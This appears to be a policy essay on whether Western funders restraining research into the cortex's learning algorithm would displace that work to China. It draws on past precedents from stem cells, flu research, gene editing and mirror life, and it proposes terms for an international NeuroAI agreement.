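In both cases the discovery comes years later and the West does a smaller share of the work. With high dependence, research outside the West falls by 15 per cent, but its share rises from 40 to 53 per cent because the West has halved its own research. With these starting numbers, the outside share would fall only if *d* exceeded *l* by more than two thirds. A critic who looks only at shares will therefore nearly always conclude that restraint gives away the lead, even when it has slowed everyone's research.

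Co-authorship gives a rough idea of how large *d* might be. In CSET's collection, about 12 per cent of the papers had a partner in North America, Europe or Australia. Suppose that halving Western research would stop half of these joint papers, and that the same held for everyone outside the West. Research outside the West would then fall by about 6 per cent, or 2.4 of its 40 units. Since the West gave up 30 units, *d* would be 2.4 divided by 30, or 0.08.

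A rate of 0.1 is therefore close to what lost partnerships alone would produce. For *d* to reach 0.3, research outside the West would have to fall by 9 units, or more than a fifth. Having fewer papers to read and fewer Western-trained recruits would have to reduce laboratories' output considerably. The surveys and the scientists' complaints make this plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

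The two effects would also happen at different times. A Chinese institute could hire an unemployed postdoc within months, but the lack of students she would have trained might not affect it for years. If *l* were 0.2 from the start and *d* rose from zero to 0.3 after five years, research outside the West would first rise from 40 to 46 units and then fall to 37, so a study done after three years would show only the increase.

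The delay from restraint also depends on how much of the work is already done. If scientists had already completed 800 of the 1,000 units, the rest would take two years without restraint, 2.6 years with high leakage and 3.1 years with high dependence. The percentage increase is the same as before, but the delay shrinks to about 8 months with high leakage and 14 months with high dependence. Byrnes observes that neuroscientists have already published a vast number of papers on the cortex, which is a reason to take the shorter delays seriously.

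### Secret results

Publication restraint works differently, because the West continues the research. Suppose it still does 60 units a year but keeps 30 of them secret. Nobody loses a job, so *l* might be zero. With *d* at 0.3, others would do 9 fewer units because they had less to read, which would reduce their output from 40 units to 31.

Scientists without access to the secret work could then build on 61 units of new work a year, 30 published by the West and 31 from elsewhere. They would need 16.4 years to reach 1,000 units. Western teams that shared their secret work with each other could use all 91 units a year and reach 1,000 in 11 years. In the high-dependence case, a funding cut would delay everyone to 15.6 years.

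Secrecy would slow China about as much as a funding cut would, but delay the West by only a year. It is therefore the better policy for someone who mainly fears that China will be first, while a funding cut is better for someone who fears the discovery itself, whoever makes it. Byrnes's hope that the cortex will stay mysterious for longer fits the second view. The difference between the two policies would narrow over time, since students who can't publish on a subject tend to leave it.

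Secrecy would be hard to keep because researchers in the field meet so often. In 2020 the Institute of Automation said it sent more than 320 of its staff abroad each year for short exchanges and received more than 700 foreign guests. Visitors can learn a great deal in conversation, including which approaches have failed. To keep *d* high, Western laboratories would have to restrict talks, visits and shared data as well as papers, which would also cut them off from each other.

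CSET's 2023 study adds that hiding research can make rivals assume the worst. It cites the Cold War "missile gap", when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. Chinese officials who noticed that Western papers on cortical learning had stopped might conclude that someone had made a breakthrough, and fund more such research themselves. The leakage rate would then be well above zero, even though no scientist had moved.

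### Luck, private firms and rediscovery

So far the arithmetic has treated the discovery as a job of fixed size, like digging a tunnel. It could instead come from a lucky idea. Suppose each unit of research has a one in 1,000 chance of producing it. The average waits are the same as in the table, but the discovery could come next year or take decades. The chance of a discovery within ten years is

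1 − exp(−10 × *T* / 1,000),

where *T* is the world's research in units a year. Multiplying this by the outside share gives the chance that somebody outside the West makes the discovery within that time.

| Chance within ten years | No restraint | High leakage | High dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone makes the discovery | 63% | 53% | 47% |
| Somebody in the West is first | 38% | 21% | 22% |
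| Somebody elsewhere is first | 25% | 32% | 25% |

If dependence is high, Western restraint lowers the West's chance of making the discovery in the next ten years and leaves others' chance unchanged, even though others now do most of the research. If leakage is high, others' chance rises by seven percentage points, and someone who fears a Chinese discovery far more than a Western one might think the delay isn't worth that increase.

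The calculation assumes that all the leakage goes abroad, but some could go to private firms instead. If Flourish took up 10 of the 30 units and published nothing, laboratories elsewhere would lose as much published research as if the work had stopped. In the high-dependence case, they would continue with 34 units a year. But Flourish could combine its own 10 units with the 64 that everyone else published, and reach 1,000 in 13.5 years instead of 15.6. Restraint would then have given a private company an advantage over everyone else in a search that had been open.

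Rediscovery has the opposite effect on the total. Laboratories that can't read each other's results will repeat experiments and try the same bad ideas, so some of their units add nothing new. The figure of 16.4 years for outsiders under secrecy is therefore probably too low. But groups that start from the same public data are quite likely to make the same discovery. A Chinese team that found a learning rule in the MICrONS wiring diagram would need no further help from the West.

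## What happened when other research was restricted in one country

No Western funder has turned down research on the cortex because of AI, so the best evidence on whether restrictions move research abroad comes from other sciences. One of Germany's leading neuroscientists moved to Shanghai because of hostility to animal experiments. In 2001 the American government limited its funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and economists later measured the effect. Flu researchers halted their riskiest experiments by agreement in 2012, and China tightened its laws after a scientist in Shenzhen edited the genes of babies.

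### From Tübingen to Shanghai

Nikos Logothetis studied perception in monkeys at his Max Planck institute in Tübingen. In 2014 German television showed footage an activist had secretly filmed in his laboratory. *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020) describes months of hate mail and harassment, but its publisher, Speaking of Research, is an advocacy group that defends animal experiments. In 2015 Logothetis announced that he would switch from monkeys to rodents. The animal protection authorities investigated and found no serious violations.

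In 2018 prosecutors accused the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis of waiting too long to put down sick monkeys, and the Max Planck Society took away his responsibility for animal experiments while the case was open. The main neuroscience societies of the United States and Europe criticised Max Planck for this, according to the news page of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics. A court dropped the case at the end of the year. In January 2020 Logothetis announced that he was moving his research programme to China, along with several colleagues and their families.

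No law had forbidden his research, and other German laboratories still work with monkeys. He left because campaigners had made the work miserable and his employer had not supported him. His move is therefore much better evidence of displacement than Zhu Songchun's or Woo-Ping Ge's, since neither of them had lost anything in America.

Shanghai was already looking for scientists like Logothetis. When it opened a brain science centre in 2018, the Pudong government (2018) said the centre would explore "internationally-accepted employment and payment systems", and the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted it to bring in the world's best scientists. Logothetis got a new primate centre, which he directs with Pu Muming. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recruitment of Infrastructure Personnel at The International Center for Primate Brain Research* (2021) advertised for scientists, engineers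 and technicians to study how the brain organises itself at every scale. The primate centre's parent institute also works on brain-inspired computing, according to another job notice from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2021).

He has stayed. CEBSIT's 2026 notice, *Prof. Nikos Logothetis from Center for Excellence in Brain Science*, still lists him as the centre's director and reports that the Academy gave him a prize for international cooperation in January.

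Logothetis's monkey research wound down after 2015 and could not restart in Shanghai before 2020, so it lost about five years. China would have built up primate research without him, and his departure from Germany affected who ran the new centre more than whether it was built. Pu's institute had already cloned monkeys by early 2018, when Logothetis was still in Tübingen.

It is less clear how much of the rest of the field has moved to China. The clearest shift is in the supply of animals and in research facilities. China used to be the main supplier of laboratory monkeys to the United States, but it stopped exporting them in 2020. The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026) contrasts China's growing primate facilities with seven American centres that were meant to last a century but, after about 60 years, have had flat funding. These measures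 of capacity suggest that China's share of the results will grow, but only a count of papers by country could show how much it has already grown.

China's supply of research monkeys is also limited. Demand from drug companies there has pushed prices back to Covid-era highs. Breeders have sold their colonies in advance, and some researchers have had to put important studies on hold, according to *China’s lab monkey prices hit Covid-era highs on new drug R&D demand* (Peng, 2026). A neuroscientist who moved to China now would have to compete for animals with companies that can probably pay more.

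### America's own retreat from monkeys

The United States is now discouraging primate research for reasons unrelated to AI. The Transmitter's *What if nonhuman primate research goes away?* (2026) describes two years of moves towards substitutes such as computer models and organoids, small clumps of tissue grown from stem cells. In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration shared plans to phase out animal testing. In November the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said it would end its monkey research. The Transmitter reported that a month later Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said he wanted to stop all imports of primates for research. *FASEB Takes Action to Support National Primate Research Centers* (Cobb, 2026) adds that twenty congressional offices asked the National Institutes of Health that December to stop funding the national primate research centres within three to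 five years.

NIH then tried to close the Oregon primate centre. In February 2026 the university that runs it agreed to negotiate over an NIH offer to help turn it into an animal sanctuary. This would cost $220 million to $291 million over eight years, according to The Transmitter's *Oregon primate research center to negotiate with NIH on possible transition*. By July the university's president had told staff that there was no federal money for the conversion. The board voted instead to shrink the colony gradually and move towards other methods, while letting funded projects finish, according to The Transmitter.

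The effect so far is much smaller than the announcements suggest. The Oregon colony has 4,500 monkeys, about 5 per cent of the country's research primates, according to Templeton (2026) in *OHSU board greenlights plan for fewer monkeys in research, investments in alternatives*. That implies a national total of around 90,000. Scientific American's *CDC to End Monkey Research Program* reports that the CDC's programme had some 200 macaques, roughly 0.2 per cent of that total. Congress meanwhile gave the national centres $30 million for better facilities. In July, NAVS (2026), an American group that campaigns against animal experiments, complained that NIH had set no timeline and announced no laboratory closures.

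Some of this research depends on animals that can't be moved. Anita Disney, a neurobiologist at Duke University, planned to compare how Alzheimer's disease progresses in different parts of the cortex, using 20 elderly macaques at a research centre in Oregon with medical records going back up to 30 years. The monkeys are too old to travel safely, so she expected them to be put down if the centre became a sanctuary. A Chinese institute could have hired Disney, but it would have needed decades to replace the animals and their records.

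The European Animal Research Association (EARA) cites three neuroscientists, Cory Miller, Anthony Movshon and Doris Tsao, who argue that "biologically inspired artificial intelligence" is among the future breakthroughs that depend on monkey research. If they are right, American policy is already restraining some of the research behind brain-inspired AI, along with studies of the cortex, addiction and ageing that use the same monkeys. Researchers could measure any resulting leakage by listing the scientists now working at the seven centres and checking in five years how many have gone to China.

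### How economists measured the stem cell limits

Human embryonic stem cells come from early embryos and can turn into any kind of cell in the body. Scientists in Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Because isolating the cells destroyed embryos, President George W. Bush announced in August 2001 that federal money could pay only for research on existing cell lines. Scientists could still use private or state money for new lines, but they had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded research.

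The restrictions made embryonic stem cell research inconvenient. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how these cells become brain cells, told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his effort in the field. A separate laboratory required new staff and equipment, and time to raise money.

American stem cell research might have lost ground even without the policy, since other countries were investing more in science of every kind. To isolate the policy's effect, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, compared the field with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. RNA interference was also an exciting discovery from 1998 with strong American roots, but it faced no funding limits. Few laboratories could easily switch between the two fields, so the policy was unlikely to have pushed scientists from one into the other.

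They took 16 landmark stem cell papers from before the policy and 51 landmark papers on RNA interference. For each year they counted the new papers that cited these, and sorted them into American and foreign by the address of the author responsible for correspondence. In simplified form, they followed this ratio over time:

(American stem cell papers ÷ foreign stem cell papers) ÷ (American RNA papers ÷ foreign RNA papers).

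Suppose, with invented numbers, that Americans and foreigners wrote the same number of papers in both fields before the policy, so the ratio was 1. If Americans later wrote 30 stem cell papers for every 60 foreign ones but still matched foreigners in RNA interference, the ratio would fall to 0.5, and American stem cell research would be 50 per cent below its expected level. The real calculation also adjusted for the age of each landmark paper and for differences between years.

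| Period | American stem cell output compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

If the expected output was the same every year, these figures add up to a little under three years' worth of American research lost between 2001 and 2007. The fall began in 2001. The policy was announced that August, and a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so the policy can't explain much of that year's drop. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop partly to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration froze the grant applications that NIH had invited. A funder might therefore slow cortical research just by saying it was under review.

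Rich universities led the recovery. Output from the top 25 universities fell by about a third on average, compared with 46 per cent at other American institutions, and by 2004 the top group had almost completely recovered. Harvard founded a stem cell institute that year and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. International partnerships also helped. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001, while the number by Americans alone fell further and for longer. State governments also promised money, but little of it had arrived when the rebound began.

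### Where the stem cell work went

A fall in the American ratio could mean that Americans did less or that foreigners did more. After separating out the American effect, Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant change in stem cell research outside the United States relative to RNA interference. If foreign laboratories had taken up most of what Americans dropped, that research should have increased. In terms of the leakage formula, leakage and dependence seem roughly to have cancelled out, although with only 16 landmark papers, the study could have missed a moderate rise.

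In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. They sorted countries other than the United States into permissive and restrictive groups, then compared each group's share of these papers with its share of papers in two similar fields.

| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
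|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| All permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Britain, Israel, Singapore and South Korea | 21% | 11% | 10% |
| China (also permissive) | 6% | 11% | 13% |
| All restrictive countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

They conclude that the American limits had no significant effect overall. This conflicts with the earlier study less than it seems to. The early fall was large in percentage terms but involved few papers, because scientists published only 42 on these cells in the first five years after the 1998 discovery. A count over the whole decade therefore mostly reflects the later years, when American research had recovered.

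The countries that lost ground were those, such as Germany, Japan, France and Italy, where law or strong social norms constrained the research regardless of who funded it. Their share of the field was less than half their share of comparable research. A limit on one source of funding slowed American scientists for a few years, while the broader restrictions kept these countries behind for a decade. These shares don't measure how much of the research moved elsewhere and how much was never done.

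Surprisingly, China had only about half the share of this field that it had in the two others, even though its rules were permissive and its science was growing quickly. In interviews that Vakili and colleagues cite, researchers in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference. But existing skill seems to have mattered more than ambition or size. Israel, Singapore and Britain, which already had some of the few groups able to grow the cells, were among the countries that did unusually well.

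That is somewhat reassuring for Western funders, but they shouldn't rely on it much. China's laboratories are far stronger now than in 2005, and Shanghai already has the kind of expertise in brain research that Israel had in stem cells. The United States may soon provide a newer test, because in January NIH (2026) stopped funding research that uses human fetal tissue from elective abortions. That limit, too, applies only to the agency's own money.

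### A pause that flu researchers agreed

By 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each produced bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. Critics feared an accident or someone copying the work. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers from several countries, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and Chen Hualan of the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute, agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. When it ended, the researchers said that laboratories could resume once their own governments had set rules, so those with American funding had to wait longer.

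The pause held because few laboratories could do the work safely and their directors knew one another. The directors also gave up little, since everyone expected to resume. An attempt to keep parts of the two original results secret failed much sooner. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the scientists to leave out important details, but it changed its mind in March 2012. Both papers were in print by June. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his paper to the journal, then granted it.

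Chen's laboratory in Harbin published a paper on hybrid bird flu viruses in May 2013, four months after the pause ended, and some Western scientists condemned it. The publication date doesn't show when the experiments took place, so the paper is not evidence that the laboratory broke the agreement.

The next pause came from the United States alone, which in October 2014 stopped funding experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. This initially halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10. The other 11 waited until the government lifted the pause in December 2017, and Fouchier and Kawaoka got approval to resume their best-known work only in 2019. The policy also affected some research abroad, because NIH was funding Fouchier's work in Rotterdam. Western funders have much less influence of this kind over Chinese brain-inspired AI, which gets very little foreign money.

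Scientists at Harbin continued their flu research during these years. A new strain of bird flu, H7N9, began infecting people in China in 2013 and eventually caused more than 1,500 known cases. The Harbin scientists studied the virus and developed a poultry vaccine, and human cases almost disappeared after farmers began using it in 2017. China would have wanted this research whatever the US government did, so it doesn't count as displacement. There is no good evidence that the 11 halted projects moved to China or anywhere else.

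American policy has become stricter since then. In July 2026 the government issued what NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the first explicit prohibition on dangerous research of this type. A permanent ban gives scientists a stronger reason to leave than a pause did, so more may leave now than the record from 2014 to 2017 suggests.

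### He Jiankui and China's change of law

Editing the genes of an embryo used to start a pregnancy may change the child's descendants as well as the child. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit co-hosted by the Chinese Academy of Sciences said this would be irresponsible until it was safe and society broadly agreed to it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who had trained at Rice and Stanford universities, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. A third child was born later.

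He Jiankui had returned to China in 2012, three years before Congress blocked trials like his in the United States. This weakens the case an American critic of restraint could make that the ban displaced his work. China's guidelines also forbade what he did, but they carried no serious penalty. His work needed very little equipment, so if cheap research always went wherever the rules were loosest, more edited children should have followed.

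More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's embryo-editing experiment within about a day of the news. A court in Shenzhen sent him to prison for three years in December 2019. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years, and in 2024 its science ministry repeated the ban in new ethical guidelines. Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo since, in China or elsewhere. Some private interest has returned, however. Preventive, an American start-up, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

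Chinese officials accepted this norm because many Chinese scientists already held it, the scandal embarrassed the country, and the government gave up nothing it badly wanted. The law was also easy to accept because it forbids implanting edited embryos but lets scientists study them in a dish. A comparable rule on brain-inspired AI would let everyone study the cortex and forbid only the final training run. That rule would be unenforceable if ten chips are enough for the run, and the gene editing case does not show that China would accept limits on the research itself.

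### Which of these the cortex resembles

The table gives rough judgments of the four cases and of research on the cortical learning algorithm. "State demand" means demand from governments other than the one that imposed the restriction.

| Research | Cost of equipment | Mobility of staff | State demand | Shared moral concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey neuroscience | Very high | Low: animals stay behind | Strong in China | Strong in parts of the West, weaker in China | One leading group moved after about five years |
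| Embryonic stem cells | Moderate | Moderate: most found donors or foreign partners | Strong in a few countries | Divided | Slowed, then recovered at home |
| Risky flu experiments | High | Low | Strong where bird flu is common | Shared by many specialists | Stopped, then partly resumed |
| Heritable gene editing | Low | High | Weak | Strong almost everywhere | Nearly stopped |
| Cortical learning | High for experiments, low for theory | High, especially into companies | Present in China, but modest so far | Very little | Not yet tried |

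Expensive equipment would keep some cortical research from moving to China quickly. A laboratory that records from monkeys or reconstructs wiring diagrams has the same problem as the Oregon centre, and a Chinese institute that wanted to take over its projects would need animals that are scarce even in China. But theorists can work on the public MICrONS data with an ordinary computer, so restrictions on animals or microscopes would not delay them for long.

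Most scientists, however, didn't emigrate when their research became harder to fund. American stem cell researchers stayed and looked for donors or foreign co-authors. Logothetis left only after years of harassment and a prosecution. Being refused a grant is much milder, so emigration would probably account for only a small part of any research that moved to China at first. Foreign co-authorship could matter more, because a Western neuroscientist could keep her job while a partner in Shanghai did the experiments she could no longer fund.

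China wants brain research, as its primate centres show. But its small share of stem cell research suggests that a willing government does not guarantee results.

The biggest difference from gene editing is that hardly anyone thinks studying the cortex is wrong. Scientists can agree on a danger before it exists, as biologists did when they called for a halt to work towards mirror life, but only a small group of AI safety researchers warns of a similar danger from studying the cortex. Without that agreement, neuroscientists would have no reason of their own to respect a limit. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to work around funding conditions most readily when the field is exciting, other money is available and they reject the reasons for the policy, all of which are true of cortical learning.

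The stem cell restrictions are therefore probably the best guide, and on that evidence restraint would slow Western research for several years without sending most of it to China. The recovery could come sooner this time, because Flourish already has ten times as much money as Harvard's institute had raised by 2006. But the Bush policy still funded work on existing cell lines, so a funder who refused every proposal on cortical learning would leave university laboratories with less support than stem cell laboratories had. Laboratories without rich donors would suffer most, as they did after 2001, and their staff would be the easiest for a company or a foreign institute to recruit.

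## What international rules for NeuroAI research could contain

No international agreement, even a voluntary one, limits research on how the cortex learns. Governments have agreed on principles for neurotechnology, but those principles were written to protect people whose brains a device reads or stimulates. Anyone who wanted a norm for NeuroAI would have to draft most of it from scratch. The one recent model is a 2024 warning by biologists from several countries, including China, against creating an organism that nobody can yet make.

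### What the existing norms cover

In November 2025 the 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It applies to devices and procedures that interact with the human nervous system, such as headbands that record brain activity and implants that treat Parkinson's disease. It also covers brain data and other data that can reveal a mental state, such as eye movements. Governments are supposed to protect this data, keep the use of neurotechnology at work voluntary, and prevent its use on healthy children to improve their marks. The recommendation is addressed to companies and research organisations as well as states, but it is not legally binding (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*).

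None of this would apply to a team that worked out a learning rule from public data on mouse cortex. A company that recorded people's brains to train an AI would need their consent, but could then learn anything it wanted from the recordings. UNESCO also wants governments to promote neuroscience, so a rule that slowed part of it would depart from the agency's current position. The United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026, which makes the agency a poor place to negotiate limits on American laboratories.

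China's guidance on brain-computer interfaces dates from February 2024. CSET's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024) attributes it to the AI ethics subcommittee of a national ethics commission that answers to the Communist Party. *Principles set for computer, brain links* reports that the subcommittee set out six principles, beginning with "moderate and harmless". The subcommittee is much warier of interfaces that enhance healthy people than of those that treat patients, because it thinks enhancement could increase inequality. The guidelines are non-binding and concern devices.

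A separate Chinese regulation has more force. Organisations that do ethically sensitive research must set up review committees. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* lists some of the topics that need review, including invasive brain interfaces, AI models that can manipulate public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that could endanger human life. Research on cortical learning doesn't obviously fit any of these topics, but Chinese officials could add it to the list without writing a new law.

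The International Brain Initiative links the big national brain projects, including those of China, the United States, Japan and Europe. Its founders said in 2017 that they wanted to speed up progress on "cracking the brain's code", and it still aims to spread results quickly and share data worldwide. It mentions brain-inspired AI once, as something to discuss openly with the public. Its 2026 news page lists a workshop on the responsible use of AI on brain data, but nothing about limits on AI research. In September it held a conference in South Korea on how brains produce emotion and social behaviour, with scientists from China and the United States. Byrnes wants that half of neuroscience to go faster, so the Initiative could help with his plan even if it never agreed to slow anything down.

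### How biologists turned against mirror life

Most of the large molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. In December 2024 Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and argued against making one. They also published a 299-page technical report. The technology to make a mirror bacterium is probably 10 to 30 years away.

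Five years earlier, some of the same people had wanted to build mirror bacteria. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 workshop at which about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as an exciting idea for the US National Science Foundation to fund. No immunologist attended. The agency then awarded $4 million, and public funders in China and Germany also paid for mirror biology. Opinion began to change in 2022, when Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who was studying biological risks with funding from a philanthropic foundation, took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists to explain why Esvelt was wrong, and none of them could. A larger group then spent months trying to refute the idea that mirror cells would be catastrophic, but ended up publishing the warning.

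Chinese scientists took part from the start of the public campaign. The 38 authors, including Zhang Weiwen of Tianjin University, came from nine countries, according to the university. Liu Chenli of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology and Zhu Xinguang, a plant scientist in Shanghai, also signed. Liu has since become one of four co-chairs of an international group drafting policy recommendations, which has at least four more members from Chinese institutions, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. The co-chairs serve as individuals, not as government representatives. John Glass, one of the American authors, told Ornes that the group had briefed the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore, but had talked to the Chinese government "indirectly".

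Liu's position is useful to anyone who wants a similar norm for NeuroAI. He is president of the Shenzhen institutes, which helped set up the state key laboratory for brain-inspired intelligence, so he has a stake in that laboratory. He has also already helped lead an international effort to prevent a technology before it exists.

By 2026 the warning had changed what funders and advisers said, but not the law. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders have ruled out funding work that leads to a mirror organism. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for red lines and perhaps a global forum to define them. But *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) found in February that no major scientific body had yet imposed a moratorium, even on work openly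 aimed at creating mirror life. In November *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) was still explaining the basics to officials. Nobody is known to be trying to make a mirror bacterium, which was the main goal of the warning.

Scientists have found it much harder to agree on which steps toward mirror life to forbid. A mirror ribosome, a reversed copy of the structure that builds a cell's proteins, would bring mirror life closer but might also make some drugs cheaper to produce. Zhu Ting of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror molecules, thinks that mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium would be premature. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, told Science Focus (*'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*) that nobody should draw the line "just before the final bad outcome", because a small breach would then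 put everyone at risk.

Governments are less likely to agree on limits to the search for the cortical learning algorithm than on a ban on mirror life. In *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) expect governments to accept a ban on mirror bacteria because the bacteria would be dangerous and almost useless, since chemists can already make the valuable molecules without them. They contrast this with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners an advantage. An AI that could learn like a person while running on ten chips would be closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, because it would be very valuable to companies and armies.

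Biologists had also tested the danger more thoroughly before they asked anyone to stop. A German government committee on biological safety examined the technical report in 2025 and supported its main findings. Some scientists still disagree, including the biochemist David Perrin, who points to animal studies in which short mirror molecules provoked strong immune responses. Nobody has done anything comparable for Byrnes's forecast. A foundation could pay a dozen specialists in the cortex and in machine learning, some of them Chinese, to spend six months trying to show that there is no simple algorithm that needs little computing power. The case for restraint would mostly disappear if they succeeded, and if they failed, some of them might become advocates of restraint, as Relman did.

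### Options for an agreement

No government or funder has proposed the terms below for NeuroAI. A few funders could adopt the light version by exchanging letters, but the strict version would need governments to adopt it.

| Part | Light option | Strict option |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Projects that look for a new cortical learning rule and test it in an artificial network | Any project likely to reveal such a rule |
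| Trigger | A large measured gain in learning from little data or hardware | Any brain-derived rule that does about as well as the standard training method |
| Duties | Funders notify each other | Notice, delayed release and joint evaluation |
| Participants | The largest public funders and foundations | Those, plus Chinese institutes, companies and their investors |

**Scope.** Either option would exclude medical research and work on innate drives, and reviewers would judge a project by what the team is trying to learn rather than by its equipment. The light option would cover a project if the team was looking for an unpublished rule that governs how connections in the cortex or its partner structures change, and planned to run that rule in an artificial network.

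A clinic might stimulate stroke patients' motor cortex just after they try to move, to help them use their hands again. Its doctors would need to know how long after the attempt a neural connection can still grow stronger. They might be the first to measure this fact about cortical learning, but the project would be out of scope because they test it on patients and not in an artificial neural network. If a doctoral student then built the timing rule into a small network to predict who will recover, and the network learned from far fewer examples than expected, that network would be in scope. The clinic would have to report it, but could go on treating patients and publishing clinical results.

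A laboratory that studies companionship in mice would be harder to classify. Byrnes very much wants this kind of research. The drive for company comes from the hypothalamus, but a mouse must learn which other mouse is its companion, and Byrnes expects that learning to involve the striatum, which he counts as learning machinery. The team would probably simulate the whole circuit to check its explanation. If the simulation worked with the dopamine-based learning rule that DeepMind was already using in 2013, the project would stay out of scope, because that rule has been public for decades. If only a new learning rule fitted the recordings, the project would be in scope. The team could then publish what the drive responds to and how strongly, but withhold the new learning rule and the code.

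A reviewer could not have settled either case from the grant application alone, because the sensitive part turned up later. Grant conditions would therefore need to require researchers to report unexpected findings, and the reviewers would need to include people who know machine learning. A blanket exemption for medical research would be easy to abuse, since almost any research on the cortex has some bearing on a disease.

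**Triggers.** Most projects in scope would never find anything important, so the heavier duties should begin only after a measured jump in how efficiently a system learns. A simple measure is

gain = what the best published method needs ÷ what the new method needs,

where both methods reach the same score on the same test, and "what it needs" is either training data or computation. If the best published method needs 10 million examples and the new one needs 200,000, the gain is 50.

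The test has to count everything that went into any model a team started from, or it can show a false gain. SpikingBrain's team converted an Alibaba model using only about 2 per cent of the usual training data. That looks like a 50-fold gain, but the gain disappears if the count includes the data used to train the Alibaba model.

The baseline for comparison also has to be updated as ordinary methods improve. If developers halve the computation they need every year, an ordinary system will pass a tenfold trigger in a little over three years if the baseline stays fixed. A method that does well on a small problem may also lose its advantage on a large one. A gain that falls from 20-fold to 8-fold to 3-fold as the network grows is probably harmless, but one that stays at 20-fold deserves attention even if the largest network tested is small.

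If early versions are clumsy but useful, as Greenblatt expects, the gain would rise over several years and the trigger would give advance warning. If Byrnes is right about incomplete versions, the gain might stay near one until someone had the whole algorithm, and the trigger would go off too late.

An earlier trigger could help in that case, and the learning-rule topic in China's 2021 brain project call already contains something like it. This trigger would produce many false alarms, because a rule that nearly matched backpropagation might still be very different from what the cortex does. The false alarms would be tolerable if the trigger required only a letter to the other funders, with delay and evaluation reserved for a large gain. Chinese officials could hardly call the test unreasonable, and they presumably already receive the figures it needs.

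**Duties.** Early notice would be the least burdensome duty. When a funder received a proposal covered by the rules, it would tell the other funders the subject and whether it had refused to fund the work. If the team then took the same project elsewhere, the funders would know, and over a few years they would learn how much of the refused work had moved. The notice should leave out methods and results. Armstrong and his co-authors found that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about each other's capabilities, and rivals could also learn from a detailed register which ideas looked promising.

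Delayed release would apply after a trigger. Physicists have done this before. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent a journal their paper on plutonium in January 1941, and it appeared in 1946 with the original date of receipt, so they kept the credit. The length of the delay matters less than one might think, because another group may publish first. Suppose others would take three years on average to find and publish the same rule, with the same chance every month. A hold of *T* years then keeps the rule from the public for an average of

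3 × (1 − exp(−*T*/3)) years.

A one-year hold gains about 10 months and a two-year hold about 17, but a five-year hold gains only about 29. Long delays would also do the most harm to students, who need publications to get jobs. A hold of 12 to 24 months, which the funders could renew, looks reasonable.

Students would also need a way to prove what they had done. A laboratory can run a finished paper through a program that turns it into a short string of characters, called a hash, and publish only the hash. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the hash, but anyone who later sees the paper can confirm that it hasn't changed since the hash was published. Universities and journals would have to agree to accept this as evidence of who did the work first.

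In a joint evaluation, specialists from at least two countries would test the new system together, ideally at the laboratory that built it and without seeing its code. They should start with small networks and agree in advance when to stop, since Byrnes thinks a single large training run could produce superintelligence. Even a careful test would show evaluators what is possible, which might be the most useful information of all. For example, a Chinese evaluator might see an American system learn a language from very little data.

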